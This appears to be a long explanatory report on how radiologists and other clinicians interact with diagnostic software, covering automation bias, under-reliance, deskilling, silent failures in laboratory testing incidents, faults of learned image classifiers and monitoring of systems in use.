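If software flags 85% of cancers and readers would have found 85% of those on their own, raising the software's sensitivity to 90% may not be enough to help readers find more cancers. The software helps most when it flags cancers that readers tend to miss. A program that mainly flags obvious cancers can make readers less accurate, even if its sensitivity is high.

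The bottom row is the share in Taib and colleagues' test set, which they deliberately filled with the program's errors. A badly set threshold can produce something similar in practice. At the shared threshold in the Swiss programme, the software flagged only 66% of cancers on the Philips machine. A radiologist who had learned to trust the software on the other two machines would have been poorly prepared for so many missed cancers.

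In live use, readers have so far gained more from the software than they have lost. Readers in MASAI found more cancers with software than without it, and *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports a significant rise in detection among 60 American-style general readers using a different program. Neither result shows that the readers were free of bias.

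*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a radiography experiment in which participants interpreted an image alone and then saw the software's answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the software was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, software that was right more than about a quarter of the time would raise average accuracy. Students gained 13.0 points when it was right and lost 9.6 when it was wrong, so it would have to be right more than about 42% of the time to raise their average. These averages give equal weight to a missed cancer and a false alarm, which a screening service should not do.

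### What reduces the bias

The most popular remedy is to have readers commit to an answer before they see the software's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the software's results from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the results and could revise.

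Reading first made the radiologists more independent but not more accurate. Among findings on which experts usually agree, they were right 66% of the time when the software was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its output from the start. When the software was right, those who read first were right 94% of the time and the others 96%. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who read first and 91% for the others, while the software alone reached 94%. The radiologists who read first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, so they mostly ignored the software's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step did not slow them down.

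In a more recent experiment in Milan, researchers shifted 30% of a program's grades for 200 mammograms by one step, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*. Six radiologists followed the altered grade in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before making their own assessment, and switched to it in 33.9% when they saw it afterward. The researchers recommend that radiologists make their own assessment first, but doing so hardly helped.

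The two experiments differed in how readily readers revised their answers, possibly because the veterinary radiologists had 33 answers per image to go back over, while the radiologists in Milan had a single grade. In either case, asking readers to answer before they see the machine's result is not much of a safeguard if they can then change their answers in either direction.

A stricter rule would let the software add a recall but never remove one, as in the extra read that the Aberdeen service tried. The human readers never knew which images the software had left unmarked, so they could not be reassured by a missing mark. The study did not measure automation bias directly, and the extra read raises the recall rate. But this design removes the cause of errors of omission without relying on anyone's vigilance.

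Explanations look promising, but with large reservations. When radiologists in Milan were also shown a coloured heatmap of the areas that had influenced the program, the share of wrong grades they followed fell to 17.8% if they saw the grade first and 17.2% if they saw it second. But the heatmaps came in the last of three sessions with the same mammograms, so practice may explain some of the improvement. If the researchers altered only the grade, the heatmap would still have reflected the program's original analysis, and the mismatch could have revealed the error, whereas a program that was really mistaken would produce a heatmap that matched its mistake. A heatmap is also of little help when the program has detected nothing.

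Dratsch's team suggested showing readers how confident the program is, but Fogliato and colleagues' data give reason for caution. The software in their study displayed a percentage for every finding and marked those scoring 60% or more with a red triangle. Radiologists who saw the results from the start reported 20% of findings with scores just below 60% and 48% of those just above it. Among radiologists who read the images before seeing the results, the figures were 25% and 40%. Real differences between the findings therefore explain some of the jump, but the triangle also had a clear effect, even though readers could see the score. A service that wants readers to use the score should probably leave out the triangle.

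Hiding that a reading came from software seems to be a mistake. In the French experiment, second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who or what had made the first reading, and in 13.6% when they did not.

Fewer marks would save time. Readers in Taib and colleagues' study took a median of 25 seconds over examinations with no marks and 34 seconds over those with four or more. The researchers want manufacturers to reduce missed cancers without adding marks, but changing the threshold can't do both. A lower threshold raises *s* but also produces more marks, and too many marks could lower *a*, as they probably did with the first mammography software.

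The "safety net" alerts in the German PRAIM study avoided most false marks. But the same software labelled some examinations "normal" before anyone read them, which can lead to errors of omission. A service could switch off these labels and keep the alerts.

Training is harder to judge. The French radiologists had a 30-minute practice session and the summary of the program's typical errors, and they were good at rejecting its false alarms. But all of them had the same preparation, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. Dratsch's sham program began with ten correct suggestions in a row, which hints that a supplier's demonstration containing only successes may teach readers to trust the program too much. A better introduction would include cancers that the program missed.

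A service can also seed its ordinary reading lists with old examinations in which the software missed a cancer that later tests confirmed. Evans and colleagues' study of rare cancers, which added old cases to radiologists' ordinary work, shows that this is practical. The experiments above did not test whether seeding keeps readers alert. Its more certain use is to measure *b* under working conditions. About 90 readings of such cases would estimate a value near 39% to within ten percentage points, with a somewhat wider margin if only a few readers take part. The cases must be rare enough not to change how readers behave, and someone has to remove them from the system before it sends any letters. If *b* is much lower than the same readers achieve without the software, the service should show them the software's results only after they have finished reading.

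## When readers overrule a correct machine or lose skill

A reader can also reject the software's result when it is correct. This matters most in arbitration, where humans make the final decision about women whom the software flagged but the first reader cleared.

### Ninety-three overruled flags

Warren and colleagues measured how many of the software's correct flags arbitrators uphold. They used examinations of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, 45,602 of which were usable, and knew which women were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. One arm used the original decisions of both human readers. In the other, Google's program replaced the second reader. Under the centres' own rules, 8,732 cases needed arbitration, and 22 readers working in pairs made new decisions on them.

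The program did well as a replacement. After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with the program and 48.0% with two humans, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. Both results met the study's five-point non-inferiority margin. Using the program would have cut reading time by an estimated 36% at one centre and 44% at the other.

The program had also flagged many cancers that were found only later, but few of those flags led to a recall. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

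| When the cancer was found | Two humans: flagged | Two humans: recalled after arbitration | Human and program: flagged | Human and program: recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screens (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screen (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |

Before arbitration, using the program raised the number of later cancers flagged from 51 to 124. After arbitration, the numbers were 21 and 31.

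Arbitrators overruled the program's flags on 93 women with cancer: 13 whose cancer was found at the original screen, 28 with interval cancers and 52 whose cancer was found at the next screen. They also overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 flags on healthy women. An arbitrator who overruled the program was therefore right about 25 times out of 26. Recalling all 2,400 women would have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9.2%.

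*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's own account of the study, says that the panels "mistakenly overruled" the program on the 93 women. That gives the program too much credit, because it had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women whose cancer location Warren and colleagues knew. It had marked a cancer in the other 48, but in 20 of those it had also marked other places.

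A cancer that is found two or three years later may be very faint or invisible on today's mammogram. The arbitrators saw a box, with no score or explanation, around tissue that might look ordinary. If that tissue looked the same three years earlier, that is normally a good reason to think it harmless. The program did not use earlier images, which existed for three quarters of the 93 women, compared with about half of all the women who went to arbitration in the program's arm. False marks probably made correct ones easier to dismiss, since a reader who sees that one box is plainly wrong has less reason to believe the next. The 93 women had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

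Recalling these women might not have helped all of them, because the clinic will probably send a woman home if further X-rays and an ultrasound scan show nothing to biopsy.

Distrust of software can explain only part of the loss. Among women who were flagged by at least one reader and later found to have cancer, arbitrators cleared 75% when one of the readers was the program and 59% when both were human. But only one of the 22 arbitrators had used AI before, and most said afterwards that they only "somewhat trusted" the program. More than half thought it flagged too many calcifications, specks of calcium that are often harmless.

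### How much weight radiologists give a prediction

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured under-reliance more directly. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease on chest X-rays, with or without a program's estimate and with or without the patient's history. The program had an AUROC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined its estimates with theirs reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained useful information that the program's lacked.

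Seeing the program's estimate reduced the average gap between it and the radiologists' answers by 18% but did not make their answers more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's history, which the program did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

To find out why, the researchers fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two sources:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the program's evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

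Here the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the program's estimate would be if the patient had the disease than if not. Someone who combined the sources perfectly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, but these radiologists had a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of disease at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and the program provides independent evidence with a strength of 8. The odds should rise to 2 to 1, or 67%, but with the estimated weights the radiologist would reach only about 34%.

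The radiologists also treated the program's estimate as independent evidence, although it was based on the same image. Suppose the program gives a 30% probability for a disease that fewer than 30% of patients have. Taken alone, that estimate should raise suspicion. But if the radiologist has already seen a worrying shadow, 30% should be mildly reassuring, because the program would usually give a higher figure for an image with such a shadow. The radiologists tended to become more suspicious anyway. As a result, the program's estimates helped when they put the probability of disease very low and did harm when they were uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

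This is consistent with the experiments on automation bias, because a radiologist who gives every prediction a little weight can gain too little from the good ones and still be misled by some of the bad ones.

The reference standard was the average opinion of five chest specialists, so a participant who noticed something the specialists had overlooked would have been marked wrong. The findings held under several other definitions of the right answer, though all relied on radiologists' opinions. The participants had seen 50 worked examples and might have learned more from months of daily use. Their results also varied a good deal, and 48% did better with the program than without it.

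### Dividing the cases instead

If radiologists combine their judgement with the program's so poorly, it may be better to give each case to one or the other. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out the best division for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs. Even if missing a case is extremely harmful, radiologists would read only about half the X-rays, most of them without seeing the program's estimate, and the program would decide the rest. Compared with having a radiologist read everything at $10 a case, this would save about $4.90 a case and reduce the harm from errors.

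The researchers calculated these results and did not try dividing cases between software and radiologists in practice. They considered one disease at a time, whereas a hospital that leaves an X-ray to software has to account for everything the X-ray might show. They also assumed that radiologists would read their share of the cases the same way they had read the full mix.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested dividing cases between people and a program, but the task was to judge whether written statements were true. They first measured how accurate people were at each level of the program's confidence, then used the results to design and test five arrangements. In the best one, the program decided the cases it was confident about, and people decided the rest with its estimate in view. Hiding the estimate from people made no detectable difference.

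When people had to make every decision, they did better if they saw the program's estimate, and a three-level signal worked about as well as an exact probability. This is encouraging for services where the law requires a human to decide, but the task was checking facts, which is very different from reading X-rays.

People underused the program here too, but mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, whereas the radiologists' model suggested that they gave the program too little weight. If overconfidence is the cause in a particular clinic, readers may need to see their own error rates as well as the software's accuracy.

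The best division of cases between people and software also depends on the model. The fact-checkers used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. The researchers estimate that people should still decide some cases with the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but that this would be only negligibly more accurate than using the model alone.

### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

A reader who uses software every day may get worse at working without it. This matters when the software fails or can't process a case, and also because an independent human check depends on the reader's own skill.

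The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious areas on the live video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it. They compared examinations done without the software at four Polish centres in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after, covering 1,443 patients in all.

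The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the first period to 22.4% in the second. HMP Global Learning Network gives a confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After statistical adjustment, the odds of finding one were 31% lower in the second period.

The study can't show that the software caused the fall of a fifth in three months, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. Anything else that changed at the same time, such as the workload or the mix of patients, could be responsible. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of an adenoma, so even a modest change in who attends can move the detection rate. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's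 *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned that other factors might explain the result, and according to a press release on Scimex, the researchers stressed the limits of an observational study.

Even if the software was the cause, the doctors may have searched less carefully when the usual marks were missing, without losing any skill. That would be just as bad for the patient but probably easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

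A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

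| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100–1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. Once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

This doesn't refute the Polish study. The confidence intervals include a loss of about five percentage points in either group, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, so it could have missed a loss confined to smaller ones. And the experienced doctors had gained nothing from the software, so perhaps they never came to depend on it. A loss of skill is plausible enough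 for a service to check for, but its size is unknown. Both studies looked at live searches with a camera, and the effect on people who read still images could be quite different.

The software might even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with it later scored better on quality measures than those who trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

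### When normal images leave the worklist

Software can also change readers' skills by removing normal cases from their worklist, even if it shows them no output. Nash and colleagues expect radiologists to tire and make more errors on the harder cases that remain, and worry that those who rarely see normal X-rays will lose confidence in calling one normal.

The size of the change depends on the software. In Storey and colleagues' silent trial at five NHS sites, radiologists had reported about 47% of the chest X-rays as abnormal. Removing the X-rays that the software cleared would have raised that share to about 57%. Radiologists would still have read about 21,800 normal X-rays that the software had not cleared, but they would have lost most of their practice with plainly normal ones.

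The change is much larger in mammography. In the AITIC trial, standard reading found 6.3 cancers per 1,000 women overall, but about 16 per 1,000 among the women whose examinations the software left for human readers. This could help, because readers seem to miss fewer cancers when cancer is more common, but they would probably also recall more healthy women. A shift in what readers consider normal isn't always harmful, but a service should expect one and watch the recall rate.

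Trainees are at greater risk because they are still learning to recognise a normal image. Nash and colleagues point out that some radiologists consider this harder than recognising a diseased one.

### Which remedies have evidence

Nash and colleagues suggest mixing some normal X-rays back in and taking more frequent breaks, but they don't report testing either. Returning a small number of X-rays would not restore the old mixture. At the NHS sites, returning a fifth of the cleared X-rays would lower the abnormal share only from 57% to about 55%. But the returned X-rays could also serve as the random sample used to check the software for misses. For trainees, Nash and colleagues propose teaching lists of normal images, or having them report X-rays that the software has already cleared. In the second case, a trainee who knows what the software decided may just agree with it.

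Regular sessions without software might maintain skill, but the colonoscopy studies did not compare them with continuous use. The Polish result is a little discouraging, because those doctors were still doing some examinations unaided when their detection rate fell. Unaided sessions are more clearly useful for measuring skill. To have a good chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, a service would need roughly 800 unaided colonoscopies before the software arrives and another 800 afterwards. That is feasible for a department but not for most individual doctors. In mammography, readers could instead read the same kind of stored test set without software once a year.

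Warren and colleagues suggest reducing wrong overrulings by telling readers how overruled cases turned out. Their arbitrators had trained on 100 cases that showed the program's decision and the true outcome, but the study had no untrained group for comparison, and nobody received feedback during it. In live screening, feedback on the hardest cases takes up to three years to arrive, so a service would do better to start with old examinations. It should include, in realistic proportions, the healthy women whom the program flagged and arbitrators rightly cleared, because a reader who saw only the missed cancers might learn to recall almost everyone the program flags.

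Warren and colleagues also propose showing a confidence value for each mark and having the program use earlier images, which would address the arbitrators' main complaints. They suggest sending women with very high scores straight to recall, without arbitration. MASAI's instruction on the top 1% came closest to testing this, but the trial can't isolate its effect. Skipping arbitration would probably catch few of the 93, since a cancer too faint for two arbitrators to accept is unlikely to have a very high score.

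## How automated tests fail without anyone noticing

Human readers make different mistakes, so when one reader's accuracy drops, the others' usually does not. Clinics that use the same program get the same errors, so a single fault affects many more people and can be harder to notice.

### One fault in 50 clinics

Suppose 50 clinics each test 2,000 people a month, and 1% of those people have the disease, so each clinic tests 20 people who have it. If the only reader at one clinic loses 10 percentage points of sensitivity, that clinic misses two more cases a month. The same loss in software used by all 50 clinics adds 100 missed cases a month.

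No single clinic is likely to notice. If the software used to find 90% of cases, each clinic's monthly count falls from 18 to 16, but chance typically moves that count by about four. A clinic would need around a year and a half of records before the shortfall stood out. Across all 50 clinics, the count falls from 900 to 800 in the first month, more than three times the usual variation, so anyone who looked at the pooled figures would see the fault almost at once.

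A second opinion is also less useful when it comes from the same software. If two readers each miss 20% of cases independently, both will miss only 4%, whereas two copies of the same program will miss the same 20%. Human readers fall somewhere in between because they all tend to miss the faintest cancers. But a single correction can fix a shared software fault everywhere.

The best-documented silent failures come from laboratories. The causes of the three incidents below were a measurement that drifted upward, a threshold that staff set wrongly and a mistake in a calculation. None of the incidents involved machine learning, but all three problems can also happen in services that use it.

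### Diabetes tests that read too high

In 2024 some English hospital laboratories using Trinity Biotech's Premier Hb9210 analyser reported HbA1c values that were too high, and doctors diagnosed diabetes in people who did not have it. According to BBC News' *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests*, at least 55,000 people needed another blood test, and diagnoses of type 2 diabetes rose by 10,000 that year, 4% more than expected. NHS England told the BBC that 16 hospital trusts used the machines, while Healthcare Management's *NHSE reveals 18 trusts with flawed diabetes tests* lists 18.

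The fault lasted for months, but the dates differ between hospitals. The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, received its first report in April 2024. Pulse's *Thousands of patients at risk of wrong blood glucose results* describes "intermittent issues" at the Luton and Dunstable hospital that might have affected 11,000 people. South Tees Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust says its problem affected only tests between 1 July and 22 November 2024. It blames the manufacturer's supply of calibrator, the material a laboratory uses to set the analyser. Trinity Biotech stressed the importance of following its instructions.

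Laboratories seem to have noticed the problem first. HSJ, a trade journal for health service managers, reports that one trust with about 1,500 people to retest had raised it with the supplier. At least four other NHS laboratories had concerns but decided they did not need to retest anyone.

A small upward error is hard for the usual checks to catch. Suppose a patient's true value is 6.3, the same as last year, and the analyser adds 0.3. The result is 6.6, just over the usual limit of 6.5 for diagnosing diabetes. That is well within the range of believable values, and the change from last year is too small for either of the delta checks described earlier to hold the result. Control samples are the best protection against a steady shift, but they can miss a shift that comes and goes between control measurements.

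A wrong diagnosis can also go unnoticed when a later normal result seems to show that treatment worked. A woman in Hull learned in October 2024 that she had type 2 diabetes. She later took the maximum dose of metformin, a drug that lowers blood sugar, for four months, and had stomach trouble and dizziness while taking the drug. When a new test in April 2025 showed no diabetes, she assumed that the metformin had worked. Later that month she learned that the earlier results might have been wrong. NHS England considers the clinical risk to patients low because most would first receive advice on diet and exercise.

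### Coronavirus tests with the wrong threshold

Immensa, a private company, ran a laboratory in Wolverhampton that tested swabs for the British government's coronavirus programme, NHS Test and Trace. The laboratory used PCR, which detects the virus's genetic material. The machine measures how much of this material is present, but laboratory staff set the wrong threshold for a positive result.

UKHSA's *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation* covers 417,000 tests between 2 September and 12 October 2021. The health agency, which took over the programme that October, would have expected about 52,000 positives (12.5%), but the laboratory reported 9,000 (2.2%). The agency first estimated 43,000 false negatives and later revised this to about 39,000, or roughly 950 a day.

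The people tested were the first to notice the problem, because many had tested positive on a lateral flow test, a quick home test, and then received a negative PCR result. A health protection team recorded the first such cases in Bristol on 8 September. Similar reports came from Swindon five days later and then from many other places. Test and Trace registered an incident on 22 September but kept sending samples to the laboratory until 12 October, almost five weeks after the Bristol report.

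The programme already had the figures that would have revealed the fault. A daily email listed the share of positive results at each laboratory, and Immensa's was below 1% on most days but jumped as high as 18.9% in late September. The team that sent the email concentrated on delays and samples that gave no result. It did not actively monitor the share of positives, because this also depends on where the samples come from. Care home staff without symptoms, for instance, are less likely to be infected than people who go to a test centre because they feel ill.

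The investigators also suspected the wrong test. Their clinical advisers said the lateral flow tests were probably at fault, which was reasonable at first because PCR was more accurate. An internal review later criticised the "steadfast assumption" that "it could not possibly be the laboratories or PCR tests". On 22 and 30 September, local staff suggested that Immensa might be the cause, because the share of positives at the Weston-super-Mare test site had dropped since its samples started going to Wolverhampton. UKHSA found no evidence that anyone followed this up. The team responsible for laboratories did not join the discussions until about 7 October. Concerns about patient confidentiality also delayed the obvious check, which was to match each person's lateral flow and PCR results.

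Checks before the contract began had not helped either. In August, Immensa reported that its test agreed perfectly with those of two other laboratories. UKHSA could not tell whether that comparison was too weak to reveal a wrong threshold or whether staff changed the threshold afterwards. Government assessors approved the laboratory from documents, without a visit. They asked for the full verification report within 14 days, but there is no record that they received it.

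Estimates of the harm rely on modelling, because nobody can trace each infection to a particular false result. The estimated number of deaths varies slightly, from 20 in ITV News' *Investigators estimate 20 deaths and 55,000 infections linked to blunder in Wolverhampton* (2022) to 23 in BBC News' *Immensa lab errors may have led to 23 Covid-19 deaths*. UKHSA concluded that no single action by Test and Trace could have prevented the error. That may be right, but the programme could have ended it sooner.

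### A mother's age after the year 2000

In 2000 the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield screened pregnant women for the risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Its software combined blood results with the mother's weight, the length of the pregnancy and the mother's age, which matters most. After the turn of the millennium, the program calculated age wrongly.

The error lasted from 4 January to 24 May, when the laboratory tested about 4,000 women. Herbert (2000), in *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*, reports that 154 of them were wrongly told they were at low risk. One 32-year-old woman's risk changed from 1 in 570 to 1 in 150 when the hospital recalculated it. Many laboratories at the time used 1 in 250 as the cutoff for high risk. The woman then had to decide late in pregnancy whether to have amniocentesis, which carries a risk of miscarriage.

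The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that the official inquiry found 150 wrong results. Four of the women tested gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had late abortions. The inquiry found that the service's earlier success had made staff overconfident. When the results looked odd, they assumed that the mix of women being tested had changed.

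According to both newspaper accounts, a routine audit found the error. *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, Chozos's University of Glasgow thesis, shows that there were earlier warnings. A nurse outside the laboratory worried that too few women were coming back as high-risk, and kept track of her own results. Several attempts to alert the laboratory failed. Someone in the laboratory also noticed that correcting a woman's date of birth didn't change her calculated risk, which was direct evidence of the fault. Staff had asked for audits, then had to find out weeks or months later whether anyone had done them.

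The nurse did well to notice anything, because the laboratory was missing about eight high-risk women a week across nine hospitals, or fewer than one a week at a typical hospital. The laboratory had all the results and should have been able to see the drop more easily, but it had no other hospital to compare notes with because no other in Britain used the program for this purpose.

In both Sheffield and Wolverhampton, a change in the people tested seemed to explain an unusual rate of positives. The explanation was convincing because such changes do happen. A laboratory can easily check it by comparing the ages of this month's patients with last month's or by sending the same samples to another laboratory.

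Chozos compared four screening incidents, including Sheffield's, and found that people outside the laboratory usually raised the first concerns. Nurses who request tests and follow up the results know roughly how many positives to expect. Laboratories keep little information about what later happens to patients, so they are less likely to notice a wrong result.

### Faults of learned image readers

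A programmer could have found Sheffield's error by reading the code. This rarely works for software that learned from example images, because nobody chose the features it uses. Such software can have faults that no one would deliberately program.

Such software can rely on a cue that is correlated with the disease in the training images but medically unrelated to it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed how this can happen. They trained a neural network on X-rays from two American institutions, one where 34% of the X-rays showed pneumonia and one where about 1% did. A program could therefore score well by recognising where an X-ray came from, and the researchers found that a network could identify the institution for more than 99.9% of images. Ranking the X-rays by institution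 alone gave an AUROC of 0.86.

The pneumonia network reached 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but only 0.82 on X-rays from a third. Testing it only at the first two would have made it look much better than it was. The Toronto kidney program may have had a similar fault, since its predictions became useless when the file format changed, even though the format contains no information about the kidney.

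Software can also perform badly in a subgroup that nobody measured separately. If it finds 92% of cases in nine tenths of patients and 60% in the rest, its overall sensitivity is still 89%. *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and had an overall AUROC of 0.87. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one.

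The program was therefore worst at finding the people who most needed it, because a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and treated. The standard test could not show this because the training labels recorded only whether the lung had collapsed. Breaking results down by age and sex would probably not have shown it either. To find the problem, someone had to know that drains matter and then mark which X-rays showed one.

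A more recent sign of the same problem comes from the AITIC trial. Most of the cancers in unread examinations were in tomosynthesis images, although fewer than half the women had that type of imaging. Eleven cancers are too few to prove a weakness, but the pattern is a reason to look further.

A third fault appears when software scores an image unlike any it was trained on. A simple classifier with two answers, "normal" and "abnormal", has to divide its confidence between them whatever the image shows, so a blurred photograph or the wrong body part still gets a score, which may be extreme. An extreme score means that the image resembles one group more than the other, but the image may not closely resemble either.

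In the trial at Indian public eye clinics, the software accepted nearly all the photographs human graders had found unreadable. A separate quality check, like the one in IDx-DR, reduces the risk of accepting unreadable images, but only for the kinds of bad image its developers thought of.

Finally, a correct result can get lost between systems. Chozos describes a Florida hospital where a nurse in the emergency department followed up patients with gonorrhoea or chlamydia. She relied on an in-house report that picked out positive results by checking one field in the laboratory's records. The laboratory then bought new equipment, which left that field empty. The tests still worked and technicians still recorded the positives, but none of them reached the report. The report looked normal because it still listed other infections.

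The nurse eventually became suspicious because she was seeing no positives. Two years later, positives stopped appearing again after someone mistakenly switched off the marker for a positive result. This time she went to the laboratory after two weeks. She normally saw two or three positives a week, so two weeks without any would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

Neither failure involved learned software, but results from learned software often pass through the same kinds of fields and reports. In Aberdeen, two human readers still checked the images of the women whose mammograms never reached the software. In a service without human readers, the outcome would depend on whether the computer system treated a missing result as unfinished work or as an all-clear.

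### Device reports and recalls

A clinic that suspects a fault can report it to the manufacturer and the regulator, who may already have heard from others. The manufacturer can then recall the product or send all users a field safety notice, which describes the problem and what to do about it. A software recall often means an update or new instructions, and the clinic may keep using the product.

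*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 products authorised by American regulators and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. The other 890 may also have faults, since a recall happens only after somebody notices a problem. Recall counts are therefore least reliable for the unnoticed failures this section describes. A product with several recalls may simply have more users, or more attentive ones, rather than more faults.

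Warnings can also take a long time to reach the people who need them. Trinity Biotech says it sent three field safety notices to all British users of its analysers in 2024, but doctors' surgeries made the decisions about treatment. The woman in Hull received her diagnosis six months after the regulator's first report, and her doctors told her they had not known about the laboratories' problems. In July 2025 the regulator said publicly that the analysers had led to wrong diagnoses. Barking, Havering & Redbridge University Hospitals NHS Trust's *SOP for Primary Care for managing patients affected by potentially unreliable HbA1c* (2025) cites the regulator's notice, which also covered changes to the instructions for using the analyser in diagnosis.

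### Who is likely to notice

The last column of the table below is partly a judgement based on the incidents above. In most rows, the first person to see the sign does not run the software.

| Fault | Visible sign | First person likely to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements or scores drift upward | More positives than usual among similar patients | Laboratory staff who compare their rate with other laboratories' |
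| Threshold too high | Fewer positives, and other tests that contradict the negatives | Patients and staff at test sites |
| Wrong patient data in a calculation | Fewer high-risk results, or a correction that changes nothing | The nurse or midwife who receives the results |
| Irrelevant cue | Accuracy falls at a new hospital | The team that tests the software on local cases |
| Weak subgroup | Missed cases have something in common | A clinician who reviews many missed cases together |
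| Unfamiliar image scored as usual | A clear result for an unreadable image | The person who took the image |
| Result lost between systems | Positives stop, or there are fewer results than tests | The nurse who follows up positive results |
| Small loss of sensitivity in shared software | Pooled detection falls while each clinic's looks normal | An analyst with figures from all the clinics |

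## Monitoring a system in use and stopping it

In Wolverhampton and Sheffield, people outside the laboratory were the first to notice the fault, which continued for weeks or months. A service that relies on software can find such faults sooner by routinely checking a few figures. It needs several kinds, because the earliest figures show little about accuracy and direct measures of accuracy can take years.

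| Signal | When it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Failed or rejected examinations | Same day | Faulty images that the software still accepts |
| Scores and flag rate | Days to weeks | Lost accuracy that leaves the number of flags unchanged |
| Disagreement with human readers | Days to weeks | Errors that both make, or that readers copy from the software |
| Confirmed diagnoses | Weeks to months | Disease in people whom nobody recalled |
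| Interval cancers | Up to three years or more | Cancers that cause no symptoms before the next screen |

### Failed and altered inputs

In the London silent trial by Kelly and colleagues, the software typically finished an examination 18 minutes after the screen, while the first human reading took about two days. A service can therefore learn within hours that the software is rejecting images. PACS-AI, the open-source platform that Kadoury and colleagues installed at six hospitals, shows a reason on the worklist whenever a program does not run. Staff can then count familiar causes separately, such as Montreal's lack of suitable images, and investigate any other cause immediately. A service also has to compare the number of examinations performed with the number of results returned, because a count of rejections misses images that never reached the software.

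Some inputs are acceptable but out of date. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes MedLog, a standard format for recording each use of medical AI, and presents findings from its use in four places. One was an intensive care unit in Bern, where a program predicts circulatory failure partly from lactate, a substance in the blood that rises when tissues lack oxygen. Among patients within eight hours of circulatory failure, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was under two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could easily conclude from the lower score that the patient was at low risk. An earlier test on stored data had found only a small effect, but it had excluded the times when measurements were missing.

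Noori and colleagues also report a case from Clalit Health Services in Israel, which uses a program to predict which chronically ill patients will need a hospital stay, so that nurses can contact them first. The program doesn't read a diagnostic test, but one of its 48 inputs is the patient's latest value of lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme measured in blood. In March 2023 Clalit switched to a new testing kit for this enzyme. By mid-year, its monitoring system had detected a shift in the values, and an investigation traced it to the kit.

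The harm avoided was probably small. The researchers simulated the predictions with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the predicted risk differed by more than 0.1 percentage points in nearly 10% of patients and by more than one point in about 1%. They do not report whether the predictions became less accurate. Still, input monitoring detected a real change within a few months, even though the change appeared gradually as patients came back for new blood tests. A message from the laboratory in March would have revealed it sooner, so anyone who changes a kit, a machine or a setting should know which programs use its results.

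### Scores and flag rates

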